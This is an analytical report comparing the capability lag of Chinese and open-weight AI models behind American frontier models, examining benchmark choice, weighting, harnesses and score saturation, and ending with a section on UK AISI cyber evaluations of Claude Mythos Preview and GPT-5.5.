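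Epoch gives two reasons why its 2026 figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. And the leading closed labs don't always release their best models. Both reasons also apply to the US–China figure, because the Chinese models are mostly open and the American ones mostly closed.

### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

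R1 convinced many people that China had caught up. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. On ECI, R1 was about three points behind o1. By mid-April, after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI had released o3, R1 was more than seven points behind.

Several later Chinese releases followed the same course:

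| Chinese release | Score gap that day | Matched-model lag that day | Next American record | Score gap after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 Jan 2025 | about 3 | 1.1 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64 days later | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, 25 Jul 2025 | about 2 | 3.3 months | GPT-5, 13 days later | 4.7 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 Apr 2026 | 6.1 | 5.0 months | GPT-5.5 Pro, 3 days later | 7.8 |
| Kimi K3, 16 Jul 2026 | about 5 | 4.4 months | Claude Fable 5.1, 47 days later | about 8.5 |

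These figures are calculated from Epoch's scores, except those for Kimi K3, which use a preliminary ECI of 155.5 that scaling01 worked out from early test results. Chinese models were further behind on release day in 2026 than in 2025, in both points and months. Four releases are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the claim that China was erasing the American lead in 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* attributed that claim to experts and recent reports in September 2026.

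The gap grew most in the second half of 2025. Qwen3-235B Thinking raised the best Chinese score to 145.26 in July, and by December it was still only 145.28. Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all came out in between and scored within a point of the July model. Over the same months, the American frontier rose by more than six points.

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

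V3.1 was much better than R1 at repairing real software faults, solving 55% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified compared with R1's 25%. But it scored slightly below R1 on Epoch's index, with a wide interval of 135 to 143, so an overall score may not reflect an improvement that matters a great deal to programmers.

When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it found the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. The results differed sharply by type of task:

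| | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.1% | 86.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored highest of the models CAISI tested on the mathematics competition and was less than a point behind on general knowledge. In software repair it scored below Claude Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old. Readers may reasonably suspect CAISI of bias, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary announced the DeepSeek results with the claim that American AI "dominates". But a biased tester would probably not have published a table in which a Chinese model comes first in mathematics, and Epoch's scores from the same months also show Chinese progress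 stalling.

Progress resumed in 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 on ECI in January. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The release of Kimi K2.6 in April cut the matched-model lag of open models from 8.4 months to 5.0 in a single day, based on Epoch's central scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind the frontier, came out four days later.

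On 16 June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and said its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was two months old then, which implied a lag of two months or less. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. On a software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI still judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out.

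GLM-5.2 held that position for only a month. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. K3 entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Korea Times reported that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released stronger models. Its rank fell so far because several American labs were close together near the top, and each could push K3 down with a single release.

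Estimates of K3's lag also differed because people used different scales. scaling01 estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on ECI. scaling01 prefers ECI for measuring general capability because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. Raschka's fixed index gave a lag of 95 days. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

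These figures measure how much earlier American models had reached K3's level of performance. China may well need longer than that to reach the current American level. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and scorers outside Epoch estimated its ECI at about 161. Extrapolating the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 projected that one would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. Mythos Preview did not affect the figures for K3, because K3 was far below its level.

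*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caught up with K3 in August at 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three behind Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, 64 days after Fable 5.1's release, which puts K3.1 Pro's release on 4 November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five days later.

Raschka's release-day lags have shortened, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, while lags calculated from ECI have lengthened. He avoids a common problem by using a single version of Artificial Analysis's main index, whose tests change from time to time. But a model's lag is always shortest on the day of its release. With no stronger open model available, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December.

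### Estimates from late 2026

The published estimates from September to December 2026 vary by a factor of about two:

| Source | Lag | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September | 4 months | Chinese open-weight models and the American frontier |
| Raschka, 3 December | 3 months | the best open-weight model and closed models |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | the best Chinese and American models, across dozens of tests |
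| ChinaTalk | 6 to 7 months | Chinese and American AI in general |
| Tom's Hardware, November | up to 9 months | a possible future gap |

Mozilla's figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and ChinaTalk's comes from its own *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Two or three of the figures of six to seven months may be the same estimate repeated, because Epoch reportedly found a gap of that size between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and "dozens of AI tests" is a fair description of Epoch's ECI.

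The nine-month figure has attracted the most attention but has the least evidence behind it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* started from Mozilla's estimate, which it gave as three to six months, and argued that the gap could grow to nine if tighter American rules on chips and distillation slowed the Chinese labs. As evidence it cited a report that Z.ai had postponed its releases for lack of computing power, and Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for K3.1 Pro. Nobody had measured a nine-month lag, and the 47 can't be compared with the 60 that K3 scored in August because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between.

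Tom's Hardware also wrote that Fable 5.2 had probably widened the gap Epoch found. This is true of the score gap and the trend lag, but a new American release does not change the matched-model lag.

Even so, a nine-month lag is quite possible without a crisis in Chinese AI. If the lag was 6.5 months at the start of December, it would reach nine months in mid-February 2027 unless a Chinese lab released something better first. It was eight or nine months at the end of 2025, before Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 brought it down. If Z.ai and others really are postponing releases, the lag will peak higher. A major Chinese release that was nine months behind on the day it came out would be better evidence of a lasting change.

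Some Chinese accounts describe a much smaller gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that it had shrunk to around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage can correspond to many months, so this doesn't contradict a lag of half a year. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, argues that the perception of China as catching up has more to do with anxiety than with test results. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind. The evidence here supports her on that point, but the margin is not comfortable, because the lag has repeatedly fallen to five months or less after a strong Chinese release.

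### Other countries

No country apart from the United States and China has come close to the frontier on its own. Europe's best-known developer is the French company Mistral AI. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.9 on ECI in Epoch AI's data from the end of that year. That was 12 points behind o3 and more than four behind R1, and its matched-model lag was about eight months. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 had been only five or six months behind. Epoch lists a newer Mistral Medium from August 2025 but gives no score for it, so these figures may understate Mistral's current position. Falcon-40B, an early entrant from the United Arab Emirates, scored about 24 points below GPT-4 in 2023. Britain has the best claim to a share of first place, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch's 2025 tables list Google's models under both the United States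 and the United Kingdom, and on that basis Britain shared the lead for 45 days through Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

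## Why do measurements of the same gap disagree?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, estimates of its lag behind the American frontier ranged from two to eight months. Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched recent American models on familiar public tests but did much worse on a few that DeepSeek had left out of its report. Testers also weighted the results differently and gave the model different software and computing budgets. Other analysts report gaps as percentages, which can look small even when the follower is many months behind.

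### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimated that the model was about three to six months behind the frontier. V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning tests and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 was 4.4 months old at the time and GPT-5.4 was seven weeks old, so DeepSeek's estimate was more cautious than these results required.

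DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a shorter lag on public scores than on CAISI's own tests. CAISI judged that on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, a lag of 2.2 months and the smallest for any record-setting open model. But on CAISI's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

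CAISI used nine benchmarks from five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were held out, so developers could not train on the questions. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles, and the other was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting command-line programs in a different programming language. CAISI committed to the suite before it saw the results. It gave each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. The weights in this table follow from that rule:

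| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
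| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |

These scores can support either the two-month or the eight-month estimate, depending on which benchmarks are used. On the last six, V4 Pro averaged 88%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.6 at 87%, as DeepSeek's own results would suggest. On the first three, it averaged 41%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5.

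The first three benchmarks carry half the total weight because the weights are set by domain, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one test each while mathematics has three. If every benchmark counted equally, those three would carry a third of the weight, and V4 Pro's average would be 14 points below GPT-5.5's instead of 20. CAISI used item response theory rather than a simple average, but the weights affect its result in the same direction. Weighting by domain is reasonable, since the three mathematics contests measure much the same skill, but it makes the result sensitive to single tests. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on one of these, the cybersecurity test, from only a subset of the problems.

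The scores only partly support the explanation that V4 Pro had memorised the public tests and so did worse on the held-out ones. V4 Pro was furthest behind GPT-5.5, by 39 points, on the cybersecurity test, which CAISI built from 285 existing challenges on an Arizona State University training platform and does not list as held out. V4 Pro may simply have been weaker at cybersecurity.

DeepSeek's own private test also points to a lag longer than two months. The test used 30 coding tasks selected from the daily work of the company's engineers. V4 Pro passed 67%, against 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 73% for Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. Each task is worth about three percentage points, so V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

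Later Chinese models produced the same kind of disagreement. yaroslavvb put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a lag of 3.4 months, while CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. yaroslavvb also found a shorter lag on release for V4 Pro than for GLM-5.2, while CAISI found the opposite.

Moonshot AI published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. scaling01 pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested agent tasks or vision, while none tested cybersecurity or work with very long documents. The estimates still differed when scaling01 converted scores into months using fitted trend lines instead of the nearest American models, with a gap of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 on ECI.

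### Objections to CAISI

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, included a pledge to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI" in its announcement of CAISI's earlier DeepSeek results. Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench's questions, so they have to trust CAISI that the test is fair.

CAISI guarded against bias mainly by fixing its test suite in advance, so it could not drop the tests on which V4 Pro did well. It also published all nine scores. But it could still have chosen domains where the Chinese model was likely to be weak. Seven months earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity, so it had a good idea of how V4 Pro would do on tests in those domains.

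V4 Pro scored 17 points below Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2, and that result is harder to dismiss on these grounds because the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government, wrote the puzzles.

The Decoder also objected to CAISI's chart of a widening gap, because the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. yaroslavvb used the same index and found that the lag of open models had shrunk, from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half. These two findings are compatible, because The Decoder was looking at a distance in points while yaroslavvb counted months, and the same distance is worth fewer months when the frontier rises faster. (yaroslavvb also compares open and closed models instead of countries, but the best open models were mostly Chinese.)

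CAISI's cost comparison can also be disputed, because the choice of American model to compare with V4 Pro depends on how capable V4 Pro is. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was not much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and not much more expensive per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. If V4 Pro is as capable as Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's results suggest, then a small, cheap model is the wrong comparison and V4 Pro's price advantage is larger. CAISI could answer that V4 Pro's overall score of 800 is much closer to GPT-5.4 mini's 749 than to Opus 4.6's 999. This dispute does not affect the eight-month lag, which was estimated without using cost.

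### Small percentages

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, which had a rating of 1,464, by 2.7%.

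The percentage gap between two Arena ratings has no useful meaning because, as with chess ratings, only the difference in points matters. A 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time, leaving out ties. Adding 1,000 to every rating would not change that prediction, but it would cut the percentage gap from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%.

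Stanford's figures allow a rough conversion into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point gap is a trend lag of just over five months. The gap was five points in February 2025, so the Chinese models fell further behind during the year when the gap supposedly closed.

Even five months may be too short, because Arena measures what voters like. Many everyday questions don't need the strongest model, and a voter may not notice when the answer to a difficult question is wrong. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their models' ratings by adapting to the platform.

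In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea found a similar gap, with Chinese models trailing US models by only 3% on LiveBench, a test made up of questions, puzzles and tasks (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap had been about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Lea's figure is probably the source of the 3% that China Daily reported the same month.

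Percentage gaps on a benchmark shrink as models approach the maximum score, even if the follower isn't catching up. Suppose that the leader always stays ten ECI points ahead, which is almost nine months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, the formula behind Epoch's index gives these scores as both models improve:

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
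|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 32% |
| 73% | 88% | 15 | 17% |
| 88% | 95% | 7 | 8% |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 3% |

An analyst who followed only this benchmark would report that the gap had fallen from 17% to 8% to 3%, much like the LiveBench series, even though the follower was still just as far behind in time.

Saturation affects CAISI's results too. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, which means V4 Pro got two and a half times as many questions wrong. CAISI's method reduces the distortion by using the odds of success instead of percentages. It still can't recover much information from the mathematics tests, because when every model scores above 90%, a handful of questions decides the order, and some of those questions may be faulty. scaling01 found a similar compression of scores in the Artificial Analysis index. Correcting for it cut the average error in predicting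 a model's ECI from its index score by 37%.

Saturation can't fully explain the LiveBench result, because scores of 81 and 83 are some way below the maximum. On the curve used in the table, they would be only about six weeks apart. V4.1 Flash was close to the best American models at the kind of problem LiveBench contains. But only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, and later that month the same DeepSeek model scored 32 on a new version of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

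### Artificial Analysis changes its tests

On 28 October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index. The best open model was three points behind the leader under the previous version, 4.3, and 12 points behind under version 5, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). No model got worse between the two measurements, so the change is close to a natural experiment on how the choice of tests affects the gap.

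Version 5 was partly meant to make the index harder to game. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already doubled the weight of private tests to 40% in September, when it also dropped GPQA-Diamond because it was saturated. Version 5 raised the combined weight of private tests and tests with hidden answers to 60%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists five tests in this share: AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and AA-Omniscience at 15% each, CritPt at 10% and AutomationBench at 5%.

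ITHome's explanation is that open models had inflated scores on public tests because their developers could train on the questions or similar ones, and that private tests removed this advantage. This fits V4 Pro's poor results on the two held-out tests in CAISI's suite and Epoch AI's observation that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

The new index may also give more weight to what closed labs do best. Version 5 puts more emphasis on long tasks that a model carries out as an agent, such as several weeks of simulated office work or changes to real software projects. American labs earn much of their money from such work, so they have good reason to train for it. If this explanation is right, open models really are further behind at these tasks, and their earlier scores accurately measured a different set of skills.

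The scores on individual tests support the second explanation more than might be expected. ITHome found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, neither of which is private. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for about three of the 12 points between the two models overall. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. That test can account for at most another 4.4 points of the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5.

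FrontierCode is a private test that awards points for changes a software project's maintainers would accept. The best open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (25.2%) but behind Claude Opus 5.5. Open models therefore don't always do worse on private questions than on public ones.

Harder tests would also have widened the gap without any difference in training. A given difference in ability produces the largest difference in points when scores are near the middle of the scale, as they are when the leader scores 68% and the follower 37%. Some of the increase from three points to 12 must come from this effect, which is the reverse of the compression in the LiveBench example.

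Artificial Analysis changed the privacy, difficulty and subject matter of its tests all at once, so we can't tell from the total how much each change contributed. A better experiment would compare public and private questions from the same test. AutomationBench might allow this, because Zapier, its developer, held back a private set of 657 tasks, which Artificial Analysis uses. If open models lost more than closed ones between the public tasks and the private ones, contamination or overtraining would be the likely cause.

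Grading could also affect the measured gap. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges. It uses several companies' models to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own company, but none of the judges is Chinese or open-weight. This grading affects 15% of the index, though there is no evidence that the choice of judges has hurt Chinese models.

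The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, as an open model. Moonshot had announced it but had not yet released its weights when version 5 came out. The best models that anyone could download then were V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both scored 32, which was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and also below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 36.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, had cited a three-point gap on the older index in its September report on open-source AI, as Tom's Hardware noted. The change affects the report's estimate of 4.4 months less, because Mozilla calculated it from METR's time horizons. Mozilla also has an interest in the result, because it campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

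Artificial Analysis now publishes a second measure, the Progress Index, for comparing models over time, because scores from different versions of its main index aren't comparable. The Progress Index uses item response theory, like ECI, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* plots it by country. The main index is still useful for comparing current models, but a change in the gap from one version to another is weak evidence of whether anyone caught up.

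### Harnesses and token budgets

DeepSeek reported a score of 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, for the same model that CAISI scored at 74%. They used different harnesses, which are the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. DeepSeek used its own, with up to 500 steps per task and room for 512,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the model's working memory. CAISI used a general-purpose harness with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other people's, probably because of differences like these.

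In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro scored 73.6% with reasoning off and 80.6% at maximum effort. CAISI also ran the model at maximum effort but got roughly the score DeepSeek got with reasoning off.

An untuned harness can make a follower look worse than it is. Opus 4.6 scores 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's, a drop of less than two points, while V4 Pro drops almost seven, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 points to five. However, CAISI's tests do not always favour American models in this way. In late 2025, CAISI measured GPT-5 at 63%, almost ten points below the score of about 72.8% in Stanford HAI's report.

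Mixing scores from different testers can distort the measured gap. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 74% on software repair, close to the 72.8% that another tester gave GPT-5, which would suggest a lag of about eight months. But CAISI's own score for GPT-5 was 63%, 11 points below V4 Pro, so the lag must have been shorter.

CAISI checked its installation of V4 Pro by repeating DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test. It got 90%, against DeepSeek's 90.1%, so a faulty installation is unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond consists of single questions answered without tools, so the check doesn't show that CAISI's harness suited V4 Pro on long tasks. DeepSeek argues that V4 Pro does not depend on DeepSeek's own software, because it scored well on two broad tests of tool use.

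Developers may also test their rivals less thoroughly than their own models. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of its comparison on million-token documents because OpenAI's service failed to answer many requests. The fairest test would give every model the same budget and let each developer adjust the harness, but it would be expensive and would measure the harnesses as well as the models.

A model's effort setting can change its score by more than the gap between two companies' models. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, as ITHome reported, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. The 23-point gain is almost twice the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing models at maximum effort shows what each lab can achieve, but comparing them at equal cost could give a quite different result.

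The evidence fits a lag of five to eight months for V4 Pro better than a lag of two months. The short estimates depend almost entirely on public tests. On DeepSeek's own private coding test, V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier. Eight months may be slightly too long, because that estimate used an untuned harness and gave heavy weight to V4 Pro's three weakest results.

### Benchmarks from different periods

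A benchmark's age also affects the gap it shows, because benchmarks stop being useful after a few years. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, defined by early scaling, reasoning and agents, and argue that using one set of benchmarks for all three is a mistake.

One paper describes a cycle in which a closed lab opens each era with a new method and jumps ahead, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. It tests leading models from each era on benchmarks from that era. For the first era, it compares Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on school mathematics, trivia, general knowledge and short programming problems. The open models ran on software and hardware from the time of release, so that later improvements would not inflate their results. In each new era, open models took half as long as in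 the one before to match the era's first closed model.

The lag behind the current frontier didn't necessarily halve each time, because the first closed model of an era is a fixed target, and closed labs have usually released something better by the time an open model matches it. DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning models within months, yet Chinese models were eight or nine months behind at the end of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues also chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste and popularity, so other benchmarks might give different speeds.

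Their argument does help explain the V4 Pro results. By April 2026, most leading labs had mastered school mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond, which were tests from the reasoning era. A follower looks close on such tests because it has had time to learn what they require. Newer tests show a larger gap, partly because the leaders have only just begun to do well on them. Relying on old tests therefore tends to understate the lag, while using only the newest may exaggerate a lead that competitors are about to close.

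The table lists the main measures and the direction in which each is probably wrong:

| Measure | Result | Probable error |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Slightly too short, because DeepSeek chose the tests |
| yaroslavvb, April 2026 | 2.2 months | Too short, because the index then relied mainly on public tests |
| CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months | Slightly too long, because of the harness and the weight on three tests |
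| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Too short, because of its generous rule for ties |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Unclear, because it covers only one kind of ability |
| Arena, March 2026 | 2.7% | Too small, because the scale has no natural zero |
| LiveBench, October 2026 | 3% | Too small, because it is one test on which top scores are already high |
| Artificial Analysis version 5, October 2026 | 12 points | Too small for downloadable models, which were 26 points behind |

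## How long does one lab's lead in cyber tasks last?

Anthropic led in cyber tasks for about five months in 2026, from the release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. No other lab's lead in this field has had such a clear beginning and end. News reports in the spring that OpenAI had caught up within weeks relied on tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. In December OpenAI had the most striking results from independent testers, but they had not yet published results from the same test for Anthropic's newest model.

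### How UK AISI tests models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Each of its narrow cyber tasks measures one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. To succeed, the model usually has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a test system.

AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would typically need. For comparisons over time it uses 70 of them, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* divides as follows:

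| Tier | Typical experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | a technical background, but little in security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

The full suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

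AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must complete a long chain of steps. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI gave the leading models of 2026 ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and recorded how many attempts reached the end and the average number of steps completed. Another range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

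Neither range had active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms. A model that finishes one can attack a small, weakly defended network, but it might still fail against a company with a good security team.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

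OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. AISI published its results a week later. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and it finished The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted. In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which did much better on the ranges:

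| | Mythos Preview, first version tested | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% | not given |
| Finished The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 22 | about 22 | not given |
| Finished Cooling Tower | none | none | 3 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the source for the last column and for GPT-5.5's third success. The Decoder reported that AISI's chart labelled the model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", so the higher figure may belong to a different version of GPT-5.5.

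The April results don't show which model was better. Together the two models finished The Last Ones five times, an odd number, so one had to finish it more often than the other. AISI would need about 290 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 20%. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so at that price the attempts would cost about $25,000 per model. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts progress in unfinished attempts, and on that measure the models were level.

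The expert tasks don't settle which model is ahead either. The published percentages for GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview and two older models all fit a total of 105 attempts per model, or 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is the right total, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. AISI's first post had reported 73% for Mythos Preview, which would have put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

The evidence for an Anthropic lead is stronger with the newer Mythos checkpoint. Its six finishes on The Last Ones, against three for the other model, are still weak evidence, because equally good models would produce a gap at least that large in Mythos's favour about 18% of the time. When Cooling Tower is included, the chance of a result this favourable to Mythos falls to about 3%.

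According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic's partners had been using this newer checkpoint since 7 April, while some early comparisons used an older internal version. The newer checkpoint was therefore not a response to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic probably led throughout April and May. The order of AISI's reports made it look as though OpenAI had drawn level and then fallen behind.

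### Epoch's Cyber-ECI

Epoch AI's comparison of the two models used far more tests. Its Cyber-ECI combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including AISI's narrow tasks and ranges, in much the same way as its general index does. Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

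"Seven months ahead of trend" means that the trend line would not reach Mythos Preview's score until early November 2026, seven months after its release. This doesn't measure its lead over the nearest rival. Two equally good models released by different labs on the same day could both be seven months ahead of trend, and neither would lead. A model exactly on the trend could hold first place for a year if its rivals were slow.

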